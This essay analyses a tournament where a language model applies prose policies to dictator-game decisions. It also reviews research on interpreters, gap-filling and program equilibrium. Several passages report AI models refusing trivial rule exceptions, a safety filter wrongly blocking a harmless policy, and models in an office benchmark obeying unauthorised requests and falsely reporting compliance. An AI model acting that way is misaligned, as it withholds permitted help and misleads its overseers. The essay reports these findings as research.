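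That leaves Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry as the only undominated policies. Glass proves that an author who thinks every policy in the pool has some chance of appearing should never submit a weakly dominated one, because the policy that dominates it has a strictly higher expected payoff. This rules out the equilibrium in which everyone submits Selfish. No author can gain by being the only one to switch, since no policy earns more than 4.11 against Selfish, but an author who sees even a small chance of meeting another policy would do better with Cooperation coalition.

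The two unconditional policies finish last, which fits Glass's summary that conditional cooperation dominates, but four of the seven conditional policies are weakly dominated as well. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry fit his other conclusion, that the surviving policies respond to whether a recipient's taking is deserved and not merely to whether it takes. Mirror, which came first, does not fit, because its choice depends only on how the recipient would treat Mirror and not on how it would treat third parties.

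Dominance also depends on which other policies are in the pool. Without Chivalry, Cooperation coalition would weakly dominate all the other policies, including Mirror. Glass acknowledges that no policy can be best against everything someone might write, because an author could always write another policy that checks for the first one's exact text and punishes only that policy.

### Punishing or protecting unconditional givers

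Unconditional givers can make a population of conditional cooperators vulnerable even when nobody is selfish. As long as everyone shares, Generous earns as much as the conditional cooperators, so nothing stops such policies from spreading. Each one adds 3.434 to what a selfish newcomer could earn. A population could therefore become vulnerable without any change in its earnings, and then be invaded by selfish policies.

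Cooperation coalition deals with this by taking from policies it classes as too generous, which makes unconditional giving unprofitable. Chivalry instead takes from any policy that would take from the givers, which makes exploiting them unprofitable. Because the coalition takes from Generous, Chivalry takes from the coalition, and the coalition takes from Chivalry too. Each earns 4.11 over their two rounds, whereas mutual sharing would have earned each 6.87.

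Conditional cooperator finishes 2.757 behind Mirror because Chivalry punishes it. The two policies make the same decisions except towards Generous, from which Conditional cooperator takes. It gains 0.677 by doing so but loses 3.434 when Chivalry withholds its own share in response. In general, a policy has to exploit more than five unconditional givers for each protector in the pool to gain overall from exploitation.

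Glass's formal definitions of these roles don't fit the matrix well. He defines an exploiter as a policy that takes from at least one other policy that shares with it. Selfish meets this definition, but so do Conditional cooperator, Intelligence and Cooperation coalition, since all four take from Generous, which shares with them. Chivalry also meets it, because it takes from Conditional cooperator and Intelligence, which both share with it. Five of the nine policies are therefore exploiters.

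The definitions that build on this one have the same problem. A first-order deterrent takes from every exploiter, and a second-order deterrent also takes from every subsidizer, meaning a policy that shares with an exploiter. If all five exploiters count, Selfish is the only deterrent of either order, because every other policy shares with at least one of the five. Glass seems to mean something narrower, since he says that every conditional policy deters "the unconditional defector". But if Selfish is the only exploiter, Generous is the only subsidizer. Conditional cooperator and Intelligence are then second-order deterrents too, like the coalition, because they take from both Selfish and Generous.

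The narrower meaning also doesn't explain why the coalition takes from Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence, none of which shares with Selfish. The explanation is probably in the coalition's text, which counts a policy as overly generous if it shares without requiring the other policy to have some willingness to share with conditional cooperators. Anti-exploiter instead tests whether the other policy is kind or cooperative. The coalition's prose rule is stricter than the formal definition meant to capture it.

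This doesn't change the scores, which depend only on the decisions, but it does affect the paper's opening claim that the successful policies "share with cooperators and take from exploiters". Cooperation coalition takes from the most cooperative policy in the pool, and whether that is punishment or exploitation depends on whose norm one accepts.

The dictator has only two options. Glass notes that the loss in combined payoff from such disagreements would fall by more than a factor of ten if dictators could choose intermediate splits. For example, a dictator who kept 40 units and gave 20 would reduce the combined payoff by only 0.11, compared with 2.76 for taking everything. The 2025 version allowed such splits, but its entries specified equal shares or nothing.

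### Two stable populations

To see which policies would last, Glass models a large population in which each policy has some share. A policy's average payoff is what it earns against each of the nine, weighted by their shares. Its share in the next step depends on that average:

```
new share of a policy is proportional to exp(β × its average payoff)
```

exp is the exponential function, and β sets how strongly payoffs affect each policy's share. If β is close to zero, all nine policies end up about equally common. If β is large, small differences in payoff produce large differences in share. Glass repeats the step until the shares stop changing.

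With β = 1 and equal starting shares, the policies' final shares roughly follow the leaderboard order, from Mirror at 19.8% down to Selfish at 1.6%. With β = 5, Mirror has 37%, Cooperation coalition 31% and Conditional cooperator 30%. With β = 20, these three have a third each. Conditional cooperator survives although the coalition weakly dominates it, because it does worse than the coalition only against policies that have almost disappeared.

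At β = 20, the result also depends on the starting population. Glass drew 2,000 random starting populations, and 79.6% of them settled on the same three policies, which he calls enforcement. The other 20.4% settled on what he calls protection, with Mirror at 30%, Chivalry at 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous at 17% each. Generous dies out under enforcement. Almost every encounter in either population is mutual sharing, and the average payoff differs by only 0.3%.

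The starting shares of Chivalry and Cooperation coalition are enough to predict the result in 91% of cases. Roughly, protection wins if

```
Chivalry's share > 0.10 + 1.3 × Cooperation coalition's share
```

If the coalition starts with 10% of the population, Chivalry needs about 23%. The coalition has the advantage because it earns 6.556 per encounter in a mixed population, compared with 6.406 for Chivalry. With β = 20, that gap of 0.15 makes the coalition about 20 times as common as Chivalry after a single step.

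A large starting share of Conditional cooperator helps protection become established, because Chivalry earns its highest payoff, 7.55, by taking from Conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperator disappears once protection is established.

The 80% and 20% figures are the proportions of starting mixtures that lead to each outcome when every mixture is equally likely. They are not probabilities for a real population, whose starting mixture would depend on what people tend to write. Glass suggests that the shares in a mixture could also represent beliefs. Before submitting, each author guesses what the others will write, works out what does well against that, assumes the others have done the same, and revises the guess. On that reading, each outcome is a self-confirming set of expectations, and which one the authors reach depends on their prior opinions about the rival norms.

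### When cooperation fails

The interpreter never saw the payoffs, so Glass can keep the 81 decisions fixed and examine what would happen with other payoffs. He sets the value of taking everything to 1 and varies the value of half. With 60 units and logarithmic payoffs, half is worth 0.835.

When half is worth less than 0.5, the exchange rate is below one, so sharing costs the dictator more than it gives the recipient, and mutual sharing is worse than mutual taking. Selfish takes over in this range, with 91% of the population when half is worth 0.05. Its share falls to 9% at 0.51 and under 0.1% by 0.55, as cooperative policies led by Mirror replace it.

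Protection needs a higher exchange rate. Suppose the population consists in equal parts of Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous, all sharing with one another. A newcomer with Cooperation coalition would share only with Mirror. It would give four fewer shares and receive one fewer, because Chivalry would take from it. Protection is therefore stable only if one share received is worth more than four given, which means an exchange rate above four. With logarithmic payoffs, this requires more than 25.6 units to divide. In Glass's calculations, the protection population first appears when half is worth 0.82, slightly above the theoretical threshold of 0.8. At 0.95, 48% of random starts lead to it.

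Glass concludes that cooperation survives for every concave payoff function, meaning one in which each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. Under such a function, half the endowment is always worth at least half as much as the whole. But a player who wants as many units as possible values half the endowment at exactly 0.5, where the benefit of cooperation vanishes. Many games and contests use this kind of linear scoring.

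The same 81 decisions give a very different ranking if the entries are scored by units received:

| Policy | Units received |
|---|---|
| Cooperation coalition | 660 |
| Chivalry | 600 |
| Selfish | 570 |
| Mirror, Conditional cooperator | 540 each |
| Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence | 510 each |
| Generous | 420 |

Selfish moves from last place to third, ahead of Mirror. The order would be the same if players valued their total winnings logarithmically, since a larger total would still be better. Mirror therefore wins only because the logarithm is applied to each round separately. That makes sense if, as Glass also allows, the payoffs describe a single round chosen at random, but not if players add up their winnings over the tournament.

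Another limitation of keeping the decisions fixed is that it shows only how the existing policies would score under other payoffs. People who knew the stakes were different would probably write different policies.

### Entrants who care about others

Glass also considers authors who value the total payoff of both players as well as their own. An author can change a decision only by changing the policy's text, and every other player's policy responds to that text. Looking at one decision at a time ignores this response. It implies that a self-interested author should always take, because taking earns the dictator 0.677 more, and that an altruistic author should always share, because sharing raises the combined payoff by 2.757. These rules are the policies Selfish and Generous, which had the two lowest scores.

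An author who gives total payoff a weight of more than about 0.197, and their own payoff the rest, would accept the direct cost of sharing with a recipient who won't reciprocate. Even a small number of altruistic authors makes protection unstable, which is surprising because the population shelters unconditional givers. Once about 11% of authors in an otherwise self-interested population care only about total payoff, enforcement is the only outcome. The same three policies prevail in every tested mixture with between 20% and 80% self-interested authors.

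In a separate calculation, all the altruistic authors submit the same policy and everyone else adapts to it. Cooperation coalition gives the highest total payoff whether the altruists make up 5% of the population or 50%, but Chivalry and Mirror are less than 0.001 behind, which is too close to favour any of the three. The evidence against unconditional giving is much stronger. Generous comes eighth of nine because self-interested authors respond with policies that exploit it. However, the calculation assumes that self-interested authors can only choose from these nine policies. In an open tournament, they could write a tenth to exploit whatever policy the altruists had agreed on.

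## Ambiguity: when one text supports several moves

A policy is ambiguous in a given situation if competent readers can apply it to the same facts and arrive at different moves. Chance alone doesn't make a policy ambiguous. "Share 60% of the time" leaves the move to chance, but everyone reads it the same way. A misreading doesn't always mean the policy is ambiguous either, because an interpreter can get a clear sentence wrong. Entrants can often fix an ambiguity by rewriting the policy, but they have less control over an interpreter's mistakes.

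Ambiguity has at least four sources:

| Source | Example of a policy | What readers may disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| A vague word | "Share with kind players." | Whether someone who is generous only to the generous is kind |
| A gap | "Share with those who always share, and take from those who never do." | What to do with everyone in between |
| Conflict between letter and purpose | "To reward cooperation, share only with policies that contain the word 'share'." | Whether to share with "I split everything equally", or with "I never share" |
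| Doubt about the other player's text | "Share with anyone who would share with me." | What a player who promises to "do what is fair" would do |

The other player's text can create ambiguity only when policies are open, and an author cannot remove that ambiguity alone. The rule in the last row is clear, but its result is uncertain because another entrant's policy is vague. The author can still specify what the interpreter should do when the other player's text is unclear.

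### Legibility and the cost of being misread

Glass calls a policy legible if conditional dictators classify it the way its behaviour warrants. Legibility depends on the interpreter as well as the policy, since one model may misclassify a text that another classifies correctly. Recognition by a language model comes in degrees, whereas in games between programs that rely on proofs, a program either finds a proof that the other will cooperate or doesn't.

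In the dictator game, an entrant loses about five times as much when it is misread as an exploiter as when it mistakenly shares with one, because a player's first 30 units are worth about five times as much as the next 30.

By the same ratio, a more lenient test that makes an entrant share with one more recipient is worthwhile if it gives the entrant at least a 20% chance of receiving one more share. Entrants should therefore lean towards sharing when in doubt, as long as other players reward leniency. Cooperation coalition sometimes punishes it. Conditional cooperator's text has an explicit instruction for the interpreter to give plausible but ambiguous recipients the benefit of the doubt.

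### Where three interpreters disagreed

To test how much the results depended on the interpreter, Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original interpreter, Claude Opus 4.6, on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The two newer models agreed with each other on 76, so they never disagreed with Opus 4.6 on the same decision, and the original answer had a majority every time. In eight rounds, Fable's safety filters wrongly flagged Chivalry's text as a cybersecurity risk and Claude Opus 4.8 decided instead, so Fable's figure partly reflects that model's decisions.

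The overall percentages include many easy decisions. Generous or Selfish is the dictator or the recipient in 32 of the 81 decisions, and the three models agreed on all 32. The five disputes are all among the 49 decisions between conditional policies, so the models were unanimous on 90% of those.

Two of the disputes concern whether Cooperation coalition should take from Anti-exploiter and Universalizability. The coalition's text supports both answers. Neither policy requires a willingness to share with conditional cooperators, so both count as overly generous under one clause. But under the text's last line, the interpreter should share with all policies that share only with cooperative ones, and Anti-exploiter and Universalizability both arguably fit that description.

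Another dispute was over whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocity, which apparently determines how Conditional cooperator treats it. Intelligence tests how complicated a recipient's policy is, so it is conditional but not obviously reciprocal.

The other two disputes were over how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator treat each other, and one of them looks like a plain mistake. All three models had Conditional cooperator take from Generous, so Chivalry, which copies how a recipient treats unconditional givers, should take from Conditional cooperator. A model that had Chivalry share instead contradicted its own answer about how Conditional cooperator treats Generous.

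If Chivalry had shared with Conditional cooperator in that one decision and nothing else had changed, Conditional cooperator would have won the tournament with a score of 59.732.

Even if all the interpreters agreed on a reading, that would not prove it correct. The tournament has no answer key, and two of the three main interpreters come from the same company. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistake.

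Researchers can test for this by hiding a contract clause whose wording they know. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel and Hoffman had six models from six companies predict the effect of a hidden clause in each of 119 commercial contracts. All six were wrong on the same five contracts, and on two of those they chose the same wrong answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, where independent errors would give about zero. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that using a panel of models replicates an answer without independently verifying it.

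### The letter and the purpose

Following the purpose of a rule sometimes means going against its wording. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compares how readily people and language models do this. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% bought the flour, while the models almost always refused.

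The researchers wrote ten such scenarios, each with six degrees of violation, and gave them to 303 people in the United States and 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People's answers depended on how far a case departed from the rule. When a pizza chain delivered only within ten miles, 90.6% refused an order from 25 miles away, but 59.6% accepted one from 10.01 miles. They also considered who was to blame. Under a rule that customers must return shirts in their original condition, 72.7% accepted a torn shirt because it had arrived torn.

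The models usually refused even when the violation was tiny. OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree of violation. Google's models were the most flexible, but they were still significantly stricter than people in 48 of the combinations.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, telling models to reason from consequences, duties or virtues, made little difference because the models found reasons to refuse under each approach. For example, when reasoning from consequences, GPT-4o argued that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. The second, having GPT-4o mini reason step by step, reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

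The third remedy, fine-tuning, worked much better. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples, in this case people's answers, either as a bare yes or no or with their explanations. The table shows the average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Yes-or-no answers | Answers with explanations | Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios |
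|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o improved more with 50 explained answers per scenario than with 303 unexplained ones, although the two results cover slightly different scenarios. Gemini did slightly better with unexplained answers, so explanations aren't always necessary. Both models also moved closer to people's judgments in scenarios they weren't trained on.

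These models are all old now, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Using what laypeople would do as the standard is also debatable, because a policy's author may want something stricter. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid application can be better when an exception would have wider consequences.

In games with open policies, a near miss may be deliberate. The price of flour might fall just short of a threshold by accident, but an entrant who knows another player's threshold can aim just short of it. If the interpreter forgives small violations, other players have a reason to commit them. A policy writer can reduce the ambiguity by stating the purpose of a rule and saying whether near misses count.

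### Filling gaps

Arbel and Hoffman's main experiment tested how well readers can work out what a document leaves unsaid. They withheld a clause from each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and offered four possible outcomes. In one dispute, a rapper cancels a concert after a fall, and the booking agency still wants its commission. The withheld clause entitled the agency to be paid unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

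Lay readers chose the right outcome 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and the six models 88%. Guessing would have given 25%. In the larger set of 119 contracts, the models averaged 87%.

The models succeeded partly because they knew what such contracts usually say. Given only a contract's title and the dispute, they still scored 68%. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. In the larger set, the models were right about 93.6% of the clauses that followed normal legal or market practice and 59.8% of those that departed from it. (A model sorted the clauses, so the division is approximate.)

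The models could also reach the right main conclusion but get details wrong. In a dispute over surplus bottles, they correctly concluded in 84 runs that the buyer had to pay, but chose the wrong price in all 84.

An interpreter probably fills gaps in a policy by assuming that the author wanted what authors of similar policies usually want. That suits an entrant with an ordinary policy of reciprocity, but an entrant with an unusual intention needs to state it. Policies tend to give an interpreter less information than contracts do (the nine in the dictator game average about 55 words), so it has to rely more on its general expectations.

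Gaps in policies are in one respect easier to fill than gaps in contracts. Arbel and Hoffman point out that a contract may omit a term because the parties couldn't agree on it, thought it wasn't worth writing down, or never thought of it. If they couldn't agree, they had no shared intention to recover. A policy usually has one author, so that problem seldom arises, although an author who never considered a case may have no intention about it either.

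Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties name a model, its version and the prompt in the contract, and run the contract through the model before signing. The parties would then see how the model fills each gap in the text and could correct anything they disliked. A tournament organiser could similarly announce the interpreter in advance and let entrants test their texts against sample opponents.

### Contested words

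Vague words are harder to study, because no hidden clause gives the right answer. American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a word, and a few have put the question to language models. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation device is a car "accessory". They worded each question in nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", another ended with "no or yes" instead, and another asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered.

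Models gave the same verdict under every wording in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, but even without the four most disruptive ones, verdicts were unanimous only about a third of the time. With the simplest wording, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

The researchers also compared the models with people who judged the same disputes. GPT-4 came closest, matching the majority in 83% of cases, but only after the researchers used people's answers to set the cutoff between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked, and the customer's policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the customer was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

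These findings are compatible with Arbel and Hoffman's, partly because the two studies used very different models. Arbel and Hoffman used the leading models of their time, while Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond predicting text, apart from GPT-4. Purushothama and colleagues also took each verdict from the probabilities of the first word, so the models could not reason before answering. They mention a follow-up in which GPT-5, with reasoning enabled, was fairly robust to changes in wording. Its judgments still correlated poorly with people's, so better models explain only part of the difference.

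The questions also differed. What a hidden clause says is a fact about one document, and the rest of that document is evidence for it. But people disagree about whether paint counts as water, and a few sentences of context can't settle that.

Models are least stable on contested questions like this. In an earlier study, Jonathan Choi had GPT-4.1 answer 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes. Arbel and Hoffman calculated that the verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings for two of the disputes, but in 28% to 52% for two others. In another test, Arbel and Hoffman asked newer models in one session whether one party should win and in a separate session whether the other party should. The answers were consistent only about 85% of the time.

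An interpreter can therefore be reliable on average but nearly random on a few decisions, and those few can determine the winner of a close tournament. Glass compares different models but reports no test of different wordings of the organiser's prompt. The disputed decisions are the ones most likely to depend on that wording.

### Longer policies

An obvious way to fix vague words and gaps is to write a longer policy. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow long policies. In each of its 65 tasks, a model does office work for a fictional company whose handbook is 20 to 124 pages long. A program then checks the result against about 13 criteria, including things the model must not do. In a task about scheduling exit interviews, the calendar had to end up with exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus three new interviews.

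The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of attempts. Most of the other leading configurations did so in less than 25%. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores. The standard is strict, since a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would meet all of them only about a third of the time.

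Ambiguity explains few of these failures. Panavas and colleagues revised any criterion that a correct reading of the handbook couldn't satisfy, so the rules were usually clear. Models lost track of details, ran a required check but ignored the result, or followed a plausible request from someone without the authority to make it. They also reported complying when they hadn't.

Giving in to an unauthorised request is the opposite of refusing to pay an extra cent for flour. The difference may arise because the flour scenario puts the rule and the exception in neighbouring sentences, whereas in the handbook tasks the model may have read the relevant rule dozens of actions before it receives the conflicting request. Following the handbook literally can also be wrong, because in some tasks its author has since changed a rule by email.

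An interpreter in the dictator game has a much easier job because it makes only one decision and reads two short texts. Still, the benchmark suggests that writing more helps an author only up to a point. The interpreter can overlook a clause added to remove a doubt, and the clause may also conflict with the rest of the policy, as happened in Cooperation coalition's text.

### When ambiguity is useful

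Some ambiguity is worth keeping because a test that leaves room for judgement can accept a partner whose wording its author did not anticipate. CliqueBot's exact matching is precise but cannot do this. Conditional cooperator's text includes an explicit instruction to the interpreter to allow for paraphrases and synonyms.

In the dictator game, a vague test caused less disagreement than a detailed one. All three models made the same nine decisions for Anti-exploiter, which relies on words such as "kind". Cooperation coalition, which has the most elaborate definitions in the pool, produced two of the five disputes. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anti-exploiter faced few hard cases in a pool where only Selfish was plainly uncooperative. The models would probably have disagreed about a policy that was kind to some players and ruthless to others.

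The best choice between loose and exact wording depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Loose wording is useful for recognising cooperation in unfamiliar language, since the dictator loses little by sharing wrongly. A threshold that others could exploit needs exact wording. An author can also keep a vague word and add an instruction such as "if in doubt, share". Readers may still disagree about whether a player is kind, but if they all agree that the case is doubtful, they will make the same move.

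## Policies that depend on each other's answer

A policy can leave the move undecided even when none of its words are vague. In Glass's tournament, the policy Mirror shares if and only if the recipient, as dictator, would share with it. Suppose Ann and Ben both submit Mirror. Ann's move depends on whether Ben would share with her, which depends on whether she would share with him. An interpreter can repeat these two steps forever without reaching an answer.

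It can instead guess both moves and check them against the rule:

| Ann | Ben | Do both moves follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | Yes |
| Takes | Takes | Yes |
| Shares | Takes | No, because each should have done what the other did |
| Takes | Shares | No, for the same reason |

A set of answers that passes this check is a fixed point. Two Mirrors have two fixed points, since they can both share or both take, and the rule doesn't favour either. Some other pairs have none. If Ben's policy were to share only with players who would take from him, no pair of answers would pass, because Ann would have to copy Ben while Ben did the opposite of Ann.

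Researchers encountered this problem in games between programs long before anyone gave it to a language model. They found two main solutions, one based on proof and the other on simulation.

### Proving that the other player will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

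Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that two FairBots do not get stuck as two Mirrors do, although each seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof. According to the theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even though we may trust that it is.

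For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program can then prove that the other cooperates, so each cooperates.
3. Therefore, if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. This follows from the programs' code, so arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "both cooperate".
5. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

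Mutual defection is ruled out because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects whenever it finds none. The argument doesn't require the two texts to match, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, unlike two differently worded CliqueBots.

FairBot cooperates even with programs that always cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. The second proof needs stronger axioms. Showing that FairBot defects against a defector requires showing that FairBot's search for a proof fails, which can't be proved in arithmetic without assuming that arithmetic is consistent.

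### When the benefit of the doubt backfires

In practice, a program cannot search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give each program a limit on the length of proof it can consider. They treat the programs as models of institutions that can inspect each other's rules, such as companies that read each other's bylaws. Two of their programs are near mirror images:

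- **DUPOC** defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate.
- **CUPOD** cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.

If the limit is large enough, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate. This is surprising because CUPOD seems more cooperative: it cooperates by default and never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The reasoning is the same as for FairBot. If there is a short enough proof that both defect, two CUPODs will find it and defect, so the existence of such a proof would make its conclusion true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

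Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other. When Critch and colleagues asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% guessed that they would defect. Most imagined an endless chain in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves something. The proof of cooperation avoids this chain by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence is verified, the programs will cooperate".

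Critch and colleagues warn that if two organisations are cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, becoming transparent could make a prediction of defection self-fulfilling. They recommend that organisations adopt rules like DUPOC's before becoming transparent. The two sides could also sign a statement that each is ready to cooperate once it concludes that the other will. Such a statement adds no enforcement and works only by triggering policies that both already have. Critch and colleagues extrapolate all this from the theorems and did not test it on real institutions.

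They also left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question for a specific proof system. They formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it.

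Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. By symmetry, a program and its swapped version must make opposite moves when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

Duclaux and colleagues also refute one of the earlier paper's worked examples, in which a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues claimed that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Since that opponent never defects, the statement is equivalent to "I will not cooperate". Proving it makes the program defect, so the statement is another self-fulfilling one. Löb's theorem makes it provable, and the program therefore defects.

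The outcome of some pairings is still unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. It cooperates with DUPOC only because its search for that proof fails. To cooperate in return, DUPOC must prove within its own limit that the search fails, and whether a short enough proof exists is an open problem. DUPOC may therefore defect against a program that cooperates with it.

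### Simulating the other player

The other solution is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a remedy, now usually called the grounded FairBot. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, summarises it in terms equivalent to these:

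```
with probability ε
    cooperate
otherwise
    run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move
```

Each program in the chain has a chance ε of answering without starting another simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.1, the average number of simulations is nine, and the chance of 50 or more is about one in 200. The innermost program cooperates and each of the others copies the answer of the program it simulates, so both players always cooperate.

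The same result follows from the probabilities. If the two players cooperate with probabilities p and q, then

```
p = ε + (1 - ε) × q
q = ε + (1 - ε) × p
```

If ε is zero, both equations reduce to p = q, as with Mirror, so any value they share is a solution. For any ε above zero, the only solution is p = q = 1, so a small chance of unconditional cooperation is enough to remove every other fixed point.

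A small ε does little to reward defection. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an opponent who always defects earns 1 + 4ε, instead of the 3 it would earn by cooperating. If opponents can also defect only some of the time, mutual cooperation is stable when ε is at most one third. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation also works on programs too opaque for proofs, such as large neural networks.

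With three players, programs that simulate each other may never stop. Suppose each program acts without simulating with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. When ε is small, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and with ε at 0.1, the process has at most an 11% chance of ever stopping. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program draw a random depth and then control the random numbers it passes to its simulations so that they stop sooner. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, this method can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player strictly more than their guaranteed payoff.

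Without shared random numbers, policies that depend on each other's answer cannot always sustain cooperation, as Cooper and colleagues show with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. This threat would deter a pirate from defecting, but only if the other two both hire lawyers whenever he defects.

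Suppose he defects at random three-quarters of the time. The other two can detect this only by running their own simulations, each of which shows a defection at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what he actually does. Both therefore hire lawyers in only nine cases out of 16, and he averages 10.75 pieces. Having the others defect in response doesn't deter him either. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs relying on simulation can sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers, provided they cannot threaten to run forever. Comparing the programs' texts, as Tennenholtz does, can sustain it.

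### How the language model resolved a circle

A language model that interprets prose neither searches systematically for proofs nor runs the other policy as a program. Glass publishes the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 for a round in which Mirror was the dictator and Universalizability the recipient. Universalizability shares if a population made up of the recipient's copies would mostly share with one another. The model reasoned as follows:

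1. Mirror's move depends on what Universalizability would do as dictator towards Mirror.
2. That depends on whether a population of Mirrors would share with one another.
3. Each Mirror's move depends on the other's, so the question is recursive and symmetrical.
4. **The recursion resolves to sharing**, because Mirror is cooperative in nature and reciprocal strategies such as Tit for Tat cooperate when they meet.
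5. Universalizability would therefore share with Mirror, so Mirror shares.

Every step except the fourth follows from the texts. To support the fourth, the model wrote that there was "no inherent bias toward TAKE" and no reason for defection to emerge from symmetry. Both remarks are true, but there is also no inherent bias toward sharing and no reason for sharing to emerge from symmetry. The comparison with Tit for Tat doesn't justify the step either, because Tit for Tat explicitly says to cooperate on the first move, while Mirror has no first move and the model in effect supplied one. Two copies of Tit for Tat that started by defecting would go on defecting forever.

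### Does the author's purpose settle it?

Glass agrees that logic doesn't force the answer, but argues that it is probably the correct one. His defence rests on four premises:

- **The text allows both answers, so something else has to decide.** This is true, but it needn't be the model's judgement. An organiser could announce that unresolved circles count as sharing, or as taking, and authors could write their policies accordingly.
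- **The author's evident purpose should decide.** Readers often fill gaps this way. However, an author who never noticed the circle may have had no intention about it.
- **Mirror belongs to the tradition of Tit for Tat, which never defects first.** This is the most doubtful premise. "I will treat you as you would treat me" can be a promise or a warning. FairBot also fits the motto, and it defects unless it has proof of cooperation.
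- **Mutual taking would defeat the purpose, because it would punish the very opponents Mirror was written to reward.** This is the strongest part of the defence, and it doesn't depend on the author being kind. Two Mirrors each earn more if both share than if both take, so a selfish author would also want them to share.

The last premise still assumes that the interpreter resolves the circular dependency the same way for both players. Each decision is a separate query, so the interpreter might decide that Ann shares with Ben but Ben takes from Ann. Ann would then earn less than if both had taken. This didn't happen in the 2026 tournament, where Mirror shared with exactly the policies that shared with it.

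Another model might choose differently. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 made the same decisions as Opus 4.6 in every round involving Mirror, which is somewhat reassuring, but all three have presumably read a lot about Tit for Tat. Glass also doesn't report whether a different prompt would change the answer.

Even if sharing is the right reading, the interpreter is partly responsible for the cooperation. Glass accepts this, calling the choice "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". The choice also affects the ranking. If the interpreter had chosen taking when Mirror met itself and when Mirror and Universalizability met in either role, with every other decision unchanged, Mirror would have given two fewer shares and received two fewer. Its score would have fallen from 59.055 to 53.541, moving it from first place to fifth.

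### Removing the circle by rewording the policy

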